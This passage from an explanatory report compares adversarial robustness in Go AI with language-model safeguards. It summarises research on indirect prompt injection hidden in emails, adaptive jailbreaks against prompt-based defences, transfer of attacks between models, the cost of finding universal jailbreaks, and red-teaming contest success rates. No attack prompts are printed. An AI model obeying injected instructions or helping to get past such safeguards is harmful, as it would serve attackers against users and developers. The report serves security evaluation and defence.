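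However, attacks required more computation relative to defence as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. But the language models they studied were far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is very uncertain whether the trend extends to those. The Go experiments don't provide a comparable trend, because Tseng and colleagues didn't repeat the nine rounds with networks of different sizes.

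*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public contest in which people attacked leading models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have been chance ($p = 0.3$). It accounts for about a tenth of the differences between models. With only 13 models, the analysis could also have missed a moderate relationship.

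Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The paper still concludes that robustness depends more on the model's family and how its developer trained it than on capability.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier contest, also found little consistent link between capability and robustness. It notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found a very weak relationship, with capability explaining 9.7% of the variation in robustness. These findings agree with the Go results that general ability doesn't guarantee robustness, although here developers can evidently make models somewhat more robust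 by working on it directly.

### Language-model safeguards under attack

As in Go, defences for language models look much stronger against fixed attacks than against attacks developed for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change the model's prompt. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers also found hundreds of ways to get past these defences.

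Stronger defences narrow this gap but don't close it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should block. Attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed, but the strongest adaptive method succeeded about a tenth of the time.

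| System | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's May 2023 network | 0% | 47% |
| Two prompt-based defences | as little as 1% | over 95% |
| Three Anthropic models | almost never | 10% to 12% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within each row. KataGo also searched more against the adaptive adversary than against the fixed one, which should have helped KataGo.

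Newer versions weren't always safer. The adaptive method succeeded 9.7% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 12.1% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The gap was much larger with a simpler method that made only one attempt, which succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. A developer therefore has to test each release again, as KataGo's developers would.

Attacks also transfer between language models in a way that resembles the nine rounds in Go. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts. Participants broke all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Similarly,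 in Go, adversary 9 beat every earlier victim, while the earlier adversaries usually lost to later victims.

Some language-model developers have done less than Wu did about attacks that were already public. FAR AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in the areas tested. The developer could have tested for this jailbreak before release, so the difficulty of anticipating new attacks doesn't explain the failure.

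The best-defended models give more reason for optimism. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested up to its 2025 report, but breaking the systems had become harder. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and defences elsewhere improved much more slowly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the added difficulty to dedicated engineering.

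For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR AI ran the same automated tests on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

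FAR AI says that surviving the test is "not a certificate of safety". The two low prices are upper limits. The $14,000 figure is less secure because it applies to one set of tools and a low-effort attacker. Against some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Still, a more than hundredfold difference in cost between models under the same test is hard to dismiss. It also suggests that many of the remaining weaknesses come from neglect, since FAR AI found that defences already existed for every type of successful attack.

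In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nearly three quarters of the 4,508 participants never broke any model.

Those rates are far below the 97% that the cyclic adversary achieved against KataGo, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can block an account that keeps making them. KataGo's developers lack that advantage because they never see most of the games people play against it.

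Even a defence that eventually fails can give governments and companies time to prepare other protections. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. Its length depends partly on the least protected capable model available, because an attacker who can't break one model can try another.
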